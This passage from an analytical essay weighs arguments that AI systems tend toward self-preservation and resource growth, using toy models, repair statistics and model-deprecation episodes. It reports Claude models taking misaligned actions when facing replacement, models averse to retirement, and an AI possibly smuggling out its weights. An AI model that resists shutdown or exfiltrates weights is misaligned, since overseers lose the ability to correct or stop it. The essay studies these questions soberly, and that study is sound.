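For example, suppose a toy world has two regions, each with four bits. The agent wants as many 1s as possible in its own region, which starts as 0000, and is indifferent to its neighbour's region, which starts as 1010. It can burn a bit, which permanently ruins it but yields one unit of energy, or use one unit of energy to flip a bit.

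Using only its own region, the agent can burn two bits and flip the other two, which leaves it with two 1s. If it burns all four of its neighbour's bits instead, it can flip all four of its own and end with four 1s. The best strategy therefore destroys the neighbour's pattern, although the agent gains nothing from the destruction itself. Even if the agent valued the whole neighbouring region at up to 1, it would still take something from it, because using the region can gain the agent 2.

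Caring more about the neighbour's region would not necessarily protect it, because the agent would then set bits there to 1 too, whatever pattern the neighbour wanted. Benson-Tilsen and Soares use their model to answer writers who expected powerful machines to trade with people or ignore them. In the model, the agent trades if trade brings in more than force does. It ignores people only if using their region would take more resources than it yields. The presence of more energy elsewhere isn't enough, since the agent could take the energy in both places.

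The argument is valid, but its conclusion depends heavily on its conditions. The agent in the model knows exactly what its actions will do. A dam that might burst, or that leads the weather service to close the site, could easily not be a "cheap lunch". Benson-Tilsen and Soares also admit that they can represent self-preservation only crudely, for instance by adding a rule that the agent loses all its useful actions if certain regions reach certain states. The model therefore supports a claim about resources much better than one about survival.

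### Would random goals favour survival?

Gallow also supposes that an agent's desires are random, and asks which choices instrumental rationality would then favour. Besides the tendency to keep its desires, Gallow finds biases toward choices that leave less to chance and choices that leave more options later. But Gallow concludes, as Clark reports in *The Veto Variable* (2026), that we should not give "better than even odds" to the agent promoting its own survival.

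A small change to the data centre's choice shows how even odds can arise without contradicting the one-in-four result. Suppose the planner can still choose between on and off, but if it stays on, chance decides whether it does forecasting, archiving or tide tables. It then compares the value of being off with the average value of the other three. If all four values are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, the average is as likely to be below the value of being off as above it, so the planner stays on half the time. Having more possible futures gives it a reason to stay on only if it has some control over which one it gets.

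Tarsney also assumes we know little about the agent's goal, but he finds more reason to expect it to seek survival. He compares positions by which outcomes an agent can bring about from each, and with what probabilities. If one position allows everything another does and more, an agent with a random goal is more likely to choose it. If it extends the agent's abilities in every direction, an agent with almost any goal would prefer it, and may accept some loss or risk to reach it.

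Tarsney applies this to survival by noting that a destroyed agent can do nothing further. A surviving agent could get the same result by doing nothing, so it has at least the same options and usually more. He calls this an idealization. The weather service might treat an idle data centre differently from one that is off, and then neither position's options would include all of the other's.

Most real choices involve this sort of trade-off, and Tarsney proves that no general ranking of power can settle all of them. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three with a 1/3 chance each. In another, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the other three with a 1/6 chance each.

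An agent that is easy to please might value three outcomes at 1 and the fourth at 0. It prefers the first position, which guarantees a score of 1, while the second gives it 5/6 on average. An agent that is hard to please might value only one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0. It prefers the second position, where it gets 1/2 on average instead of 1/3. So neither position has more power in a sense that predicts which one an agent will choose. To predict that, one would need to know what kind of goals the agent is likely to have.

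The difficulty shrinks as an agent approaches absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Such an agent could get whatever it values most, so no position could be better for it. Near-absolute power is nearly as attractive, unless the agent's prospects are already very good or it would have to give up a great deal in the attempt. The thesis would therefore be more useful for predicting the behavior of a superhuman system with a real chance of controlling events than that of one agent among many rivals. Today even the most powerful people have nothing like absolute power, and seeking more power often means giving up other things, such as a quiet private life.

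One agent can have power in this sense without reducing anyone else's. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering pizza who are all so deferential that any of them could get any topping by asking for it, so each has absolute power over the pizza. When people want different things and don't defer, one person's power is more likely to limit another's. The theorems don't establish when that happens, so by themselves they can't show that an agent would try to disempower people.

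### What the case for catastrophe would need

Thorstad argues that this gap is too wide for the theorems to support a forecast of catastrophe. The forecast needs a much stronger thesis, which he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, that many intelligent agents would probably pursue certain things so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Turner and colleagues prove a result about avoiding shutdown, but they only conjecture that optimal agents would also accumulate resources, to the detriment of others, if they cared almost as much about later rewards as about immediate ones.

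Thorstad doubts that the conjecture can be derived from the value of keeping options open. He cites Gallow's point that disempowering people might close off options, since it would leave fewer agents to interact with. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne raise a related doubt about how strongly an AI would want power. A state, for example, can seek power without destroying all its competitors, because it may give at least modest weight to the welfare of people elsewhere.

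One of Thorstad's objections concerns the counting. He imagines replacing the single off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can never leave, where it does something like counting sheep. Suppose Dreamland has 100 states in which an agent could settle, and there are three other futures. If all 103 are equally likely to be the best, the best one is in Dreamland in 100 cases out of 103. By the same reasoning used to predict that a planner would avoid shutdown, we should now predict that it will enter Dreamland and stay there.

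If a defender of the theorems accepted this, engineers could make agents safe just by telling them about Dreamland. The more natural answer is that a sensible agent would value all these states about equally because they are much alike. Thorstad is sympathetic to that answer, but points out that it means giving up the method of counting states. If 100 similar states should count as roughly one, we can't tell from the number of states alone how likely an agent is to avoid shutdown.

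Thorstad also questions what other possible goals have to do with the goal an agent actually has. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Exchanging the two numbers gives a goal that favours robbery, but that doesn't mean he could easily have had it. Adding blackmail and murder to the list greatly increases the number of exchanges that favour a crime, without making him more likely to harm her. Similarly, if an agent has good training data and some ability to learn values, its willingness to shut down may not be a matter of luck.

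Turner and colleagues anticipated part of this. They say that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, and that some reassignments may be more likely than others. The theorem about trained agents goes further by keeping only goals that fit the training record. But it then treats those goals as equally likely and assumes that training never included the states the agent can now reach. Thorstad disagrees because he expects a capable agent to carry what it has learned into new situations. If he is right, the n in n + 1 figure greatly overstates the risk. If an agent learns almost nothing in training about some kinds of shutdown, the figure is a more reasonable starting point for those cases.

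### Goals that need the machine running

All these counts include goals that a machine would achieve best by being off. The claim about systems that must keep existing covers only goals that a machine must be running to achieve. None of the theorems is restricted to such goals, so what follows is an inference from them, not a proven result.

In the choice between four futures, the restriction leaves only the six rankings that put switching off last. Switching off was best in one in four rankings before and is now best in none, and adding or removing other futures doesn't change this. Switching off is also worse when chance, rather than the planner, picks among the other futures, as long as each of them achieves the goal to some extent. Without the restriction, it was equally likely to be better or worse in that case.

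Clark makes this argument in reply to Gallow, since an early shutdown sets back such a goal however goals are distributed. Thorstad's objection to counting also no longer applies, because the conclusion doesn't depend on goals the agent might have had.

The conclusion is stronger because the premise now contains most of it. Tarsney quotes Gallow's complaint that some definitions of power make its usefulness easy to establish and therefore uninteresting, and the same objection could apply here. The remaining question is how often machines have such goals. Training may not settle this, since a planner whose goal is to issue forecasts and one whose goal is to issue them until someone asks it to stop would have the same training record if nobody had ever asked them to stop.

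The results about capacity change much less. If all three remaining futures keep the planner running, each is still best in a third of cases, and the restriction doesn't favour the one with the most servers. Tarsney's example of easy-to-please and hard-to-please agents also works equally well if all four outcomes require a running machine. The restriction adds little support for the stronger thesis that Thorstad criticises, because a data centre can run for thirty years without disempowering anyone.

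The resource model never depended on counting goals, so the restriction doesn't weaken it. But a planner that needs to issue one forecast a day, and already has enough electricity, gains nothing from damming the river. Some of its best strategies include building the dam and others don't. The extra electricity would matter if the centre's equipment might fail before the thirty years were up. Benson-Tilsen and Soares place their agent outside the world it acts on, so it never wears out unless someone adds wear to the model.

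## Why lasting requires repair, and when repair leads to growth

Real equipment wears out. Bearings dry up, disks develop bad sectors, and solder joints crack after years of warming and cooling. The data centre would have trouble lasting thirty years even if nobody tried to switch it off.

Engineers describe this with a failure rate, λ, the number of failures to expect in a given time. According to *A Fault-tolerance Linguistic Structure for Distributed Applications* (2016), they can treat the rate as constant during the "useful life period" of electronic equipment, and a unit's average life is then 1/λ. Suppose each of the centre's servers has a failure rate of one per year. A server then lasts a year on average but has only a 37% chance of surviving any given year, and about one chance in ten trillion of surviving all thirty. A constant rate also means that a server that has run for ten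 months is no more likely to fail tomorrow than a new one. Old parts usually fail more often than new ones, so the real odds would be worse.

### Spare servers and a repair crew

If one server is enough to issue the forecasts, the weather service could run two, so that the forecasts stop only when both have failed. Either can fail first, so the first failure comes after six months on average. The other server then lasts another year on average, so the forecasts continue for an average of 1.5 years, only six months longer than with one server.

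Further spares add even less. Tanguy (2008) notes in *Asymptotic Mean Time To Failure and Higher Moments for Large, Recursive Networks* that the average life of n such units running in parallel grows only as the logarithm of n. Ten servers would last 2.9 years on average, and a hundred 5.2. To average thirty years, the weather service would need about six trillion servers.

Repair is far more effective. Suppose a crew mends one server at a time and takes a week on average, so that its repair rate, μ, is 52 per year. Then, for two servers,

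**average time until both are down = (3λ + μ) / (2λ²) = (3 + 52) / 2 = 27.5 years**

The two servers run together for six months on average before one fails. The crew then has to repair it before the other fails, and succeeds 52 times in 53. On average, the crew is therefore too late in the 53rd episode. Each episode lasts about six months with both servers running plus a week with only one, so 53 episodes add up to 27.5 years.

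The speed of repair makes an enormous difference:

| Average repair time | Average time until both servers are down |
|---|---|
| No repair | 1.5 years |
| Six months | 2.5 years |
| One month | 7.5 years |
| One week | 27.5 years |
| One day | 184 years |

If a technician comes only once a year, a broken server waits about six months on average, so the centre would probably last only two or three years. This gives the weather service a strong reason to keep repair equipment and parts on site. Even with a crew that takes a week to make a repair, the centre lasts 27.5 years on average and has only about one chance in three of lasting the full thirty. If repairs take one day, the chance is about 85%.

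The formula assumes that repaired servers are as good as new, that the second server always takes over successfully, and that the crew never runs out of parts. It also assumes a particular spread of repair times, with many short repairs and a few long ones, but the exact spread matters little. *Reliability Considerations for a Two Element Redundant System with Generalized Repair Times* finds that the benefit depends mainly on the failure rate multiplied by the average repair time. If every repair took exactly a week, the pair would still last 27.3 years.

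The least realistic assumption is that the servers fail independently. A flood would ruin both at once, so a crew couldn't repair one while the other kept running. If such a flood comes every twenty years on average, the pair's average life drops from 27.5 years to less than 12.

### How often large computers fail

One failure per server per year is an invented figure, but it is close to what AI companies see in the machines they use to train models. A recent Meta training job on about 32,000 GPUs (the processors that do most of the computation in AI) had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, or one per server every 435 days, according to *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026). *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports 17 failures in 55 days on a much smaller cluster of 63 servers, or one per server every 204 days.

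Most training jobs make progress only while every processor is working, so adding servers shortens the time between stoppages. With n parts that must all work, the average time to the first failure is 1/n of the average life of one part. In an example from *MCCL* (2026), a cluster with 100,000 GPUs would probably have its first failure within half an hour, even if each network link lasted five years on average.

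*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions in 54 days when Meta trained Llama 3 on about 16,000 GPUs. Of these, 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours. Confirmed or suspected hardware faults caused 78% of the unexpected ones. The computers still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training because the operators could restart the job quickly. In the more recent job on 32,000 GPUs, hardware again caused 78% of interruptions, and the computers spent 95–97% of the time on useful training.

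Some of these interruptions came from software bugs rather than worn-out parts, and rebooting the server was often enough. But they show that a large computer lasts for months only because people and software keep repairing it.

### Where the parts come from

In the formula, the crew never runs out of parts. A pair of servers that each fail once a year will use about 60 replacements in thirty years. The weather service could buy 60 in advance, plus some extra in case more fail than expected, and store them. Stocking the centre for three centuries would be harder because batteries and some electronic parts also deteriorate on the shelf, so somebody would eventually have to make new ones.

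Even today's operators depend on outside suppliers for much of their repair work. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites an IBM report that hardware in the company's AI clusters fails at a rate of 2–5% a month, and that many of the failures need repair by the vendor.

*The Control Problem* argues that machinery that makes its own replacement parts also has to run the mines, chemical plants, chip factories and assembly plants needed to produce them. For the weather service's centre, the list would include chips, disks, fans and electricity. It would also include the machines that make those things, the silicon and copper that go into them, the vehicles that carry them, and robots to repair all of this equipment, along with spare parts for the robots.

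A self-sufficient system must make everything it needs or take it straight from nature. If it can make everything except one lubricant, it will stop some time after the lubricant runs out. A self-sufficient system would therefore look much more like an industrial economy without people than like a data centre with a robot arm. This is why *The Control Problem* counts a fully automated corporation or economy as a possible example.

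In his interview on The Jim Rutt Show, Landry points out that chip factories already keep people out of the rooms where they make chips, because people bring in dust and moisture. This makes a factory without workers easier to imagine. But people outside those rooms still design the equipment, fix it, and order the chemicals, so a clean room is much less automated than Landry's argument requires.

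### Machines that repair themselves

Data centres are already good at working around damage. At Meta, software detects many faulty servers and removes them from the job. Salpekar and colleagues tested a tool that finds the faulty server when a training job hangs. They deliberately caused about 1,500 such failures, and the tool identified the right server 97.8% of the time. Each analysis takes less than five seconds, even on jobs with 32,000 GPUs or more.

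Some faults still need people to fix them. In the 32,000-GPU job, 37 interruptions involved corrupted numbers, which can spoil the calculation without stopping the machine. Engineers traced them to seven servers, and the investigations took several hours to several days. Even when the software finds a fault by itself, it usually only stops using the broken server, and a person has to repair it.

Robots that mend their own bodies are at a much earlier stage. *Robot Metabolism* (Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues, 2024) describes a system built at Columbia University from identical bars called Truss Links. Each bar is 28 centimetres long, can stretch to 43, and attaches to other bars with magnets at both ends. The team uses the term "robot metabolism" only for robots that take in nothing but energy and robot parts, and that grow with no physical help except from other robots made of the same components.

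A single Truss Link is a bar that can only crawl forwards and backwards. In the main experiment, six of them joined into flat shapes, which combined and then folded into a tetrahedron, a pyramid with a triangular base. The tetrahedron then picked up a seventh bar and used it as a walking stick, which let the tetrahedron move down a slope more than 66.5% faster. In another test, the robot attached itself to a fresh bar, dropped one that stood in for a bar with a dead battery, and put the fresh bar in its place. This took about six minutes.

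These machines replaced a dead bar with a new one and became more capable by adding a bar. But a person steered the bars from a keyboard in all the physical experiments. The researchers needed 37 attempts to arrange the surroundings and learn the controls, then formed a tetrahedron on the sixth try after that. No tetrahedron formed in 2,000 simulated runs with random commands. The bars also had to be supplied ready-made, at more than $200 each in materials, because the robots can't make motors or batteries.

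Wyder and colleagues call applications "distant but inevitable". They expect the number and complexity of robots to outgrow what human engineers can maintain. That is a good reason to want self-repairing robots, but it doesn't make them inevitable, because people could also buy fewer robots or design simpler ones that are easier to fix.

### When repair leads to growth

Wear by itself only gives a system a reason to replace what it loses, but planning and competition can each favour growth for separate reasons.

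Landry expects more because each replacement is a chance to install something better. This is plausible, but "better" can mean more durable or more capable, and more durable parts can make a system smaller. If the weather service finds servers that last two years instead of one, the average life of the pair rises from 27.5 years to 107. The centre would then need fewer parts and less repair work, so it might close part of its workshop.

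Repair can increase a system's capacity when the new parts are more capable than the old ones. A server bought in year ten will probably be faster than the one it replaces, if only because the old model is no longer on sale, so the centre could grow more powerful without anyone planning it. But this depends on an outside industry that keeps improving its products. A self-sufficient system would have to make those improvements itself, so the effect is less certain in the case that concerns Landry most.

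Years of replacement tend to remove the faults that engineers notice, but new parts can also be worse than the old ones and introduce other faults. Salpekar and colleagues report that faulty GPU computation was once the main cause of interruptions at Meta but fell to fourth after engineers dealt with particular faults and isolated bad processors. Over the same period, problems with devices on the servers' internal connections rose from a negligible share of interruptions to 18%, and a fatal firmware bug caused a growing number of storage drives to fail.

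A stronger link between repair and growth comes from the need for spare capacity. Suppose a workshop has 100 machines that last ten years each, so that ten wear out in an average year. If it can build exactly ten a year, it will fall behind whenever more than ten fail, and about one year in twelve will bring 15 or more failures. To be safe, it needs to be able to build perhaps 15, which is five more than it needs in an average year. If it used that spare capacity every year, and had enough materials, it would grow by 5% a year and double in about 14 years. It could also leave the capacity idle until the next bad year. So reliable repair makes growth possible, but whether the surplus gets used depends on other factors.

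Reserves provide another reason to grow, because a larger store is less likely to run out. Suppose the centre has a store of spare parts that rises by one each month with probability 0.55 and otherwise falls by one. Let r be the chance that the store ever drops one below its present level. It can do this by falling in the first month, with probability 0.45, or by rising first, with probability 0.55, and later dropping two levels, with probability r². So r = 0.45 + 0.55r², which gives r = 9/11, or about 82%. A store of k parts has to drop one level k times to run out, so the chance that it ever does is rᵏ. That is 37% for a store that starts with 5 parts, 13% for 10, and 2% for 20.

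This works only if the store is more likely to rise than to fall. If the two were equally likely, the store would be certain to run out eventually, however large it was at the start. A better supply can also provide the same safety as a bigger store. If the chance of a rise went up from 0.55 to 0.60, a store of 5 would be as safe as a store of 10 was before.

But the benefit of extra parts shrinks quickly. The first five remove 63 percentage points of risk, the next five remove 23, and the ten after that remove only 12. If running out would lose the centre 10,000 forecasts, and buying and storing each spare part uses money and power that could have produced ten, the centre should start with 26 parts, because the 27th would save slightly fewer than ten forecasts on average. If ten times as many forecasts were at stake, it should start with 38 parts, only 12 more.

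The store in this calculation has no upper limit. It may never run out because it gains a part every ten months on average, forever. A shelf with room for only 20 parts will certainly be empty one day, though if it starts full, this takes 232 years on average. The average is 21 years with room for 10 parts and about 14,000 years with room for 40. A system that had to last forever would therefore need to keep expanding its reserves, but a fairly large shelf is enough for one that has to last thirty years, or even a thousand.

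Flooding may be the best physical case for real growth, because extra parts in the same building don't help much if the whole building is under water. Suppose the weather service builds a second centre in another valley, each site floods once in twenty years on average, and a flooded site takes a year to rebuild. The formula for two servers gives an average of 230 years before both sites are out of action at once, compared with twenty years before a single site floods. The second centre doubles the weather service's equipment and land, but it is probably worth having. A third would reduce the risk by much less, since much less risk would remain.

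### What growth costs

Everything the centre adds will also wear out. A crew that can repair 52 servers a year can maintain at most 52 servers if each fails once a year. Beyond that, the centre needs another crew, whose tools and vehicles also need maintenance. Upkeep rises roughly in proportion to size, while each additional spare adds less safety than the last. A system that grew only to protect itself should therefore stop growing at some point.

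Growth can also make a system less reliable if the new parts all have to work together. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a conventional training job on 100,000 GPUs would fail every 18 minutes and take 10 minutes to recover, so it would do useful work only 44% of the time. Meta would be running about three times as many processors as in the 32,000-GPU job but getting only about 1.4 times as much useful work.

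To fix this, the team divided the processors into groups that can fail separately. When a GPU breaks, only its own group restarts, while the others keep running. This cut the delay to three minutes and raised the share of useful time to 80%, so the job did about 2.6 times the useful work of the smaller one. The loss from added points of failure therefore depends heavily on design. The researchers also found that keeping just a few GPUs on standby saved much of the time spent finding replacements, which supports having a reserve.

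The opposition that growth attracts is harder to quantify. A second centre needs land and electricity that other people may want, and a centre that keeps buying land in new valleys is likely to anger people. Rutt suggested in the interview that people could turn off the electricity, and Landry agreed that this would work in the short term. In the flood example, the second site reduces the yearly risk of losing all the forecasts from 5% to about 0.4%. If building it angered people enough to raise the yearly chance of their closing both sites by more than about 4.6 percentage points, the centre would be safer with one site.

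A system too large for anyone to close would no longer have this problem. But people might close it before it grew that large, unless they approved of its growth or didn't notice it.

### Do machines have needs?

*The Control Problem* presents an argument for substrate-needs convergence that relies on the "implicit needs" of machine parts. Some biologists and philosophers would reject the word "needs" here because they think only things that make themselves can need anything.

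This objection draws on the theory of autopoiesis, or self-production. In *Autopoiesis and Cognition*, the biologists Maturana and Varela define an autopoietic machine as a network of processes that produces its own components. Those components keep the network going and mark it off from its surroundings. A living cell is autopoietic because it makes its own proteins and membranes. A car is not, because its parts come from processes unrelated to how it runs. Maturana and Varela call machines like the car allopoietic, meaning that they produce something other than themselves. The weather service's data centre is also allopoietic, because it produces forecasts.

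An organism has to keep making itself or it dies, so some things are good or bad for it. In *Naturalizing relevance realization* (2024), Jaeger, Riedl, the cognitive scientist John Vervaeke and colleagues argue that this fragility is the only source of real motivation, and that machines have only the purposes people impose on them. *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* (2023) makes the same point about AI agents, arguing that they ultimately act on behalf of the people who build them and supply their objectives.

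Maturana and Varela did not draw this conclusion themselves. They thought that observers add purpose when they describe a machine, and they called living things "purposeless systems" as well. They also thought that people might one day design a living system, and that a living system's organization did not depend on any particular material. Villalobos and Ward (2015), in *Living Systems*, distinguish this original theory from the later "enactive" approach, which attributes purposes and values to living beings but not to other natural things. Both theories start from the same circular relationship between an organism and its surroundings. Villalobos and Ward argue that purposes do not follow from that relationship, though they allow that there may be other grounds for believing in them.

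Another reply is that a machine could be autopoietic. The blog post *Minimal Autopoiesis in an AI System* (2025) imagines a solar-powered robot that notices a fault in its leg, orders a new part, checks that the part is compatible, and installs it. It could also have three processors and throw out whichever one failed. The robot would depend on deliveries, but people also depend on vitamins their bodies can't make.

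The comparison with vitamins is not quite convincing. A body uses vitamins to build and run itself, but a robot that orders a finished leg gets it from a factory that works independently of the robot. Maturana and Varela exclude the car for the same reason. The post also describes a robot that assembles the leg from three pieces, but someone else would still have made the pieces.

A self-sufficient system would meet the requirement much better, because its factories would produce the parts that keep them running. It might still not count as autopoietic if it had no clear boundary. But the objection that machines don't make themselves applies less to the self-sufficient machinery in Landry's larger argument than to present-day data centres and robots, which nobody claims are self-sufficient.

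The repair calculations also don't depend on anything mattering to the machine. A fan needs bearings in the sense that it stops without them, whether or not stopping is bad for the fan. Someone who thinks only organisms have needs can replace "needs" with "operating conditions" and still get 27.5 years.

The objection is stronger as a prediction about how machines will respond to the unexpected. Jaeger and colleagues argue that algorithms can handle only problems their rules already cover, while an organism has to work out for itself what matters in a new situation. If they are right, a centre that can replace its fans perfectly might do nothing about a new kind of corrosion nobody had told it to look for. A capable planner might notice the corrosion anyway, because fewer forecasts would go out. It would have a reason to find the cause even though its goal came from the weather service.

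## How engineers, owners and training supply the drive from outside

A data centre whose software has no goals can still last thirty years if the people who want its forecasts arrange the upkeep. They rarely do all of it by hand. Engineers write rules that restart failed programs, copy data, add servers when demand rises and order new equipment before the old wears out. None of these rules refers to the data centre's survival, but together they can produce much of what a planner with a reason to survive would do.

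### One maintenance loop, step by step

While the forecasting program is working, it writes the time to a small file every ten seconds. A separate monitoring program reads the file and restarts the forecasting program if that time is more than thirty seconds old. If the forecasting program freezes at two in the morning, the monitoring program restarts it about half a minute later.

A restart clears many software faults, but if a disk is failing, the program will soon freeze again. After three failed restarts, the monitor starts a copy on the second server from the latest backup. Backups run every hour, so the copy has to redo at most an hour's work. The monitor then takes the faulty server out of use and sends the weather service a repair order. A technician replaces the disk, and once the repaired server passes a test, it becomes the spare.

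If the program froze once a week and a person took four hours on average to notice and restart it, the centre would lose 208 hours a year. With the monitor restarting it in one minute, the centre would lose 52 minutes a year. Restarts kept Meta's training jobs going in much the same way, on a far larger scale.

This loop can also look like resistance to shutdown. Suppose an operator kills the program to end the forecasts. Half a minute later, the monitor finds an old time in the file and restarts the program, because it cannot distinguish a deliberate shutdown from a crash. If the operator then unplugs the server, the copy on the other server starts.

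Engineers usually prevent this with a setting that the monitor checks to see whether the program should be running. An operator who changes it to "off" meets no resistance. A planner with the goal of keeping the forecasts running might try to protect that setting, but the monitor has no rule for doing so. The accidental resistance is mainly a problem when the operator doesn't know about every loop. For example, another team may have built a backup site that starts whenever the main one stops responding.

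### Rules that make a system grow

Many large computer systems also adjust their own size. A common rule is

**servers needed = servers now × (current load ÷ target load)**

rounded up to a whole number. If ten servers are working at 90% of their capacity and the target is 60%, the rule calls for 15 servers. If they are working at 30%, it calls for five. The rule by itself therefore has no tendency toward growth.

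Growth can come from the way users respond. Faster forecasts may attract more users, whose requests raise the load and trigger the rule again. Suppose each server the centre adds attracts enough new requests to keep a fraction f of another server busy. Five extra servers then lead to 5f more, which lead to 5f² more, and so on. If f is 0.5, the centre adds ten servers in total, and if f is 0.9, it adds 50. If f is 1 or more, the growth continues until a limit such as the budget or the power supply stops it. Engineers can set a maximum number of servers to limit this growth.

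Replacing hardware can enlarge the centre even if demand stays the same. Suppose the weather service replaces its servers every five years, and each generation does twice as much work for the same price. If it spends the same amount each time, the fifth and last replacement within the thirty years will be 32 times as powerful as the original servers. Buying the same computing power each time would instead cut its spending on servers to a thirty-second of what it was. An accountant who fixes the budget rather than the output therefore makes the centre grow, perhaps without noticing.

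### Contracts that keep a system running

Owners have a financial reason to maintain these loops. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had together committed more than $3 trillion by late October, according to *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (The Next Web, 2026). The figure is Bloomberg's count of their future spending on data centres, equipment, energy and leases of up to thirty years, and it includes some unrelated items. All except Oracle also gave capital spending plans for 2026, which total up to $740 billion based on figures in *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (Fortune, 2026).

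Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed about $895 billion in future commitments in November, mostly for computing and infrastructure (Fortune, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...*). That is about 13 years of revenue at the $17 billion a quarter Fortune reported. Commitments this large give the company a strong reason to keep its computers busy and its sales growing.

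A long contract can keep a system running even if its owner would no longer choose to build it. Suppose the weather service leases the site of its centre for $10 million a year, whether or not it uses the site. Running the centre costs another $2 million a year, and the forecasts bring in $5 million. If the weather service had known these figures in advance, it would not have signed the lease, because it loses $7 million a year. But now that it has signed, closing the centre would increase the loss to $10 million a year, so it does better to keep the centre open. Closing would save money only if income fell below the $2 million running cost.

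The lease gives the weather service a reason to fill the building, but not with any particular program. If a new model could earn $8 million on the same servers, the owner would want to switch. Investment therefore tends to sustain the computers and the line of models more than any one version. Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, a status page for developers, says the company retires old models because it needs capacity for new releases.

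Investors who expect a return will sign leases on data centres even if they are wrong about what they are paying for. On The Jim Rutt Show, Landry attributed the push toward general AI to market forces and to a belief that it will be a panacea, and compared this to the early enthusiasm for the internet. He thinks the benefits to people are illusory in the longer run. The pressure would weaken if investors stopped expecting returns, though existing contracts could keep some centres open for years.

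Owners may also defend a system against a government. In June 2026, the United States government switched off Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model, and the company argued its own case, as Constantin (2026) recounts in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*. By the end of November, Anthropic again listed the model as active, with retirement no earlier than June 2027. It isn't clear how much the company's arguments helped, but a company can oppose the shutdown of its product even if the product has no goal of its own.

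### Users who want a model back

Some of the pressure to keep a system running comes from people with no money at stake. On August 7, 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT's menu. Many users protested, and some said they had lost a friend. Within about a day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying subscribers, and the company soon did.

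The protests delayed GPT-4o's removal from ChatGPT by about six months. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and it withdrew the model on February 13. OpenAI also said that feedback from people who preferred GPT-4o had shaped the personality of later models, so the protests may have helped some of its traits to outlast it.

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic made a more lasting promise to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of every model in significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and engineers who have them can run the model again on suitable computers. The company's reasons included users' attachment, the needs of researchers and the possibility that models have morally relevant preferences.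 It also cited tests in which some Claude models took misaligned actions when they faced replacement, which suggests that signs of a drive within a model can lead people to protect it.

The promise was still in force at the end of November 2026, when Anthropic listed 16 active models, three that it no longer recommended and six that it had recently retired. Claude Opus 4.1 had been available for exactly a year. Keeping the weights is rather like storing the data centre's software and plans in a vault. The weather service could rebuild the centre from them, but it couldn't send out forecasts until it did. Anthropic describes preserving weights as a low-cost step, whereas the cost of keeping models publicly available rises roughly in proportion to their number.

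According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the company retired Opus 3 on January 5, 2026, but did more than preserve its weights. It kept the model available to paying users of its chatbot, and to developers on request. Many users and researchers had found the model particularly compelling. In an interview about its retirement, Opus 3 described itself as "at peace with my own retirement", though it also said it hoped its "spark" would endure. Anthropic warns that the context can bias such answers, so they are weak evidence of what a model wants. Still, Opus 3 seems to have stayed available without objecting to its retirement. Anthropic has not promised to keep other retired models available.

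Some people think these measures don't go far enough. In *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, written on behalf of the research lab Anima Labs, Starlight (2026) objects to retiring models because many older Claude models seem strongly averse to it. Newer models seem less averse, but Starlight suspects that they have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with their developer. If so, training models to accept retirement calmly might not satisfy the people who campaign on their behalf.

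The essay *On model weight preservation* argues that Anthropic should not honour its promise to preserve a model's weights if the model turns out to be dangerously good at something like building biological weapons. Its developer might have to shut it down very quickly, and if the weights survived, someone could steal them or an AI could smuggle them out.

### AI that helps to build AI

People also expand AI systems by designing better successors, and AI now does part of that work. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. According to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (Decrypt, 2026), DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which DeepMind credited to more computing power and organizational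 investment.

Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's top executives, said in an interview published on November 29 that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains (The News International, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*).

The 88% figure is compatible with a large effect because it measures how often people take part, not how much they do. Suppose engineers now spend half as long as before on each of the 88% of changes they take part in, and no time on the other 12%. Each hour of their work would then produce about 2.3 times as many changes. But if coding used to take only 30% of the time needed to develop a model, and the experiments and training runs that took the rest are no faster, the whole project would go only about 1.2 times as fast.

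Kavukcuoglu's statement is harder to reconcile with the finding that progress had not sped up significantly. Things may have changed in the weeks between the two, or Kavukcuoglu may have been counting help that had not yet affected the overall pace. The October report is better evidence about the situation at the time because it rests on measurements, while the interview gives an executive's judgment. But the share of work that needs people could fall quickly.

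For now, people supply the drive. A model writes code for the next Gemini because Google has set it to work, and good code probably brings the model's own replacement sooner. The line of models becomes more capable even if no version tries to last. If the 88% fell to almost nothing, the line could improve with very little human labour, though people would still have to pay for the computers and could still decide not to run the result.

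### How training could turn pressure into a drive

So far, the pressure has come from outside the system, and it ends when people withdraw it. Training might build it into the system. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader (often an automatic program) scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more common. Suppose the weather service trains its planner this way on jobs such as mending a broken data feed, and unfinished attempts score nothing. Saving work, retrying after a crash and avoiding interruptions will then tend to raise the score on almost any job.

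The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers the training of a language model, borrows an idea from population genetics to predict which behaviours will spread. The prediction uses how common a behaviour is before reinforcement learning begins, and its advantage, g. This is how far its rewards lie above those of the alternatives, measured in standard deviations. The simplest equation of this kind is

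**change in log-odds per batch = κη × g**

where a batch is one round of training and κη is a constant for the training recipe. The log-odds of a behaviour that occurs with probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)), which is zero when p is one half.

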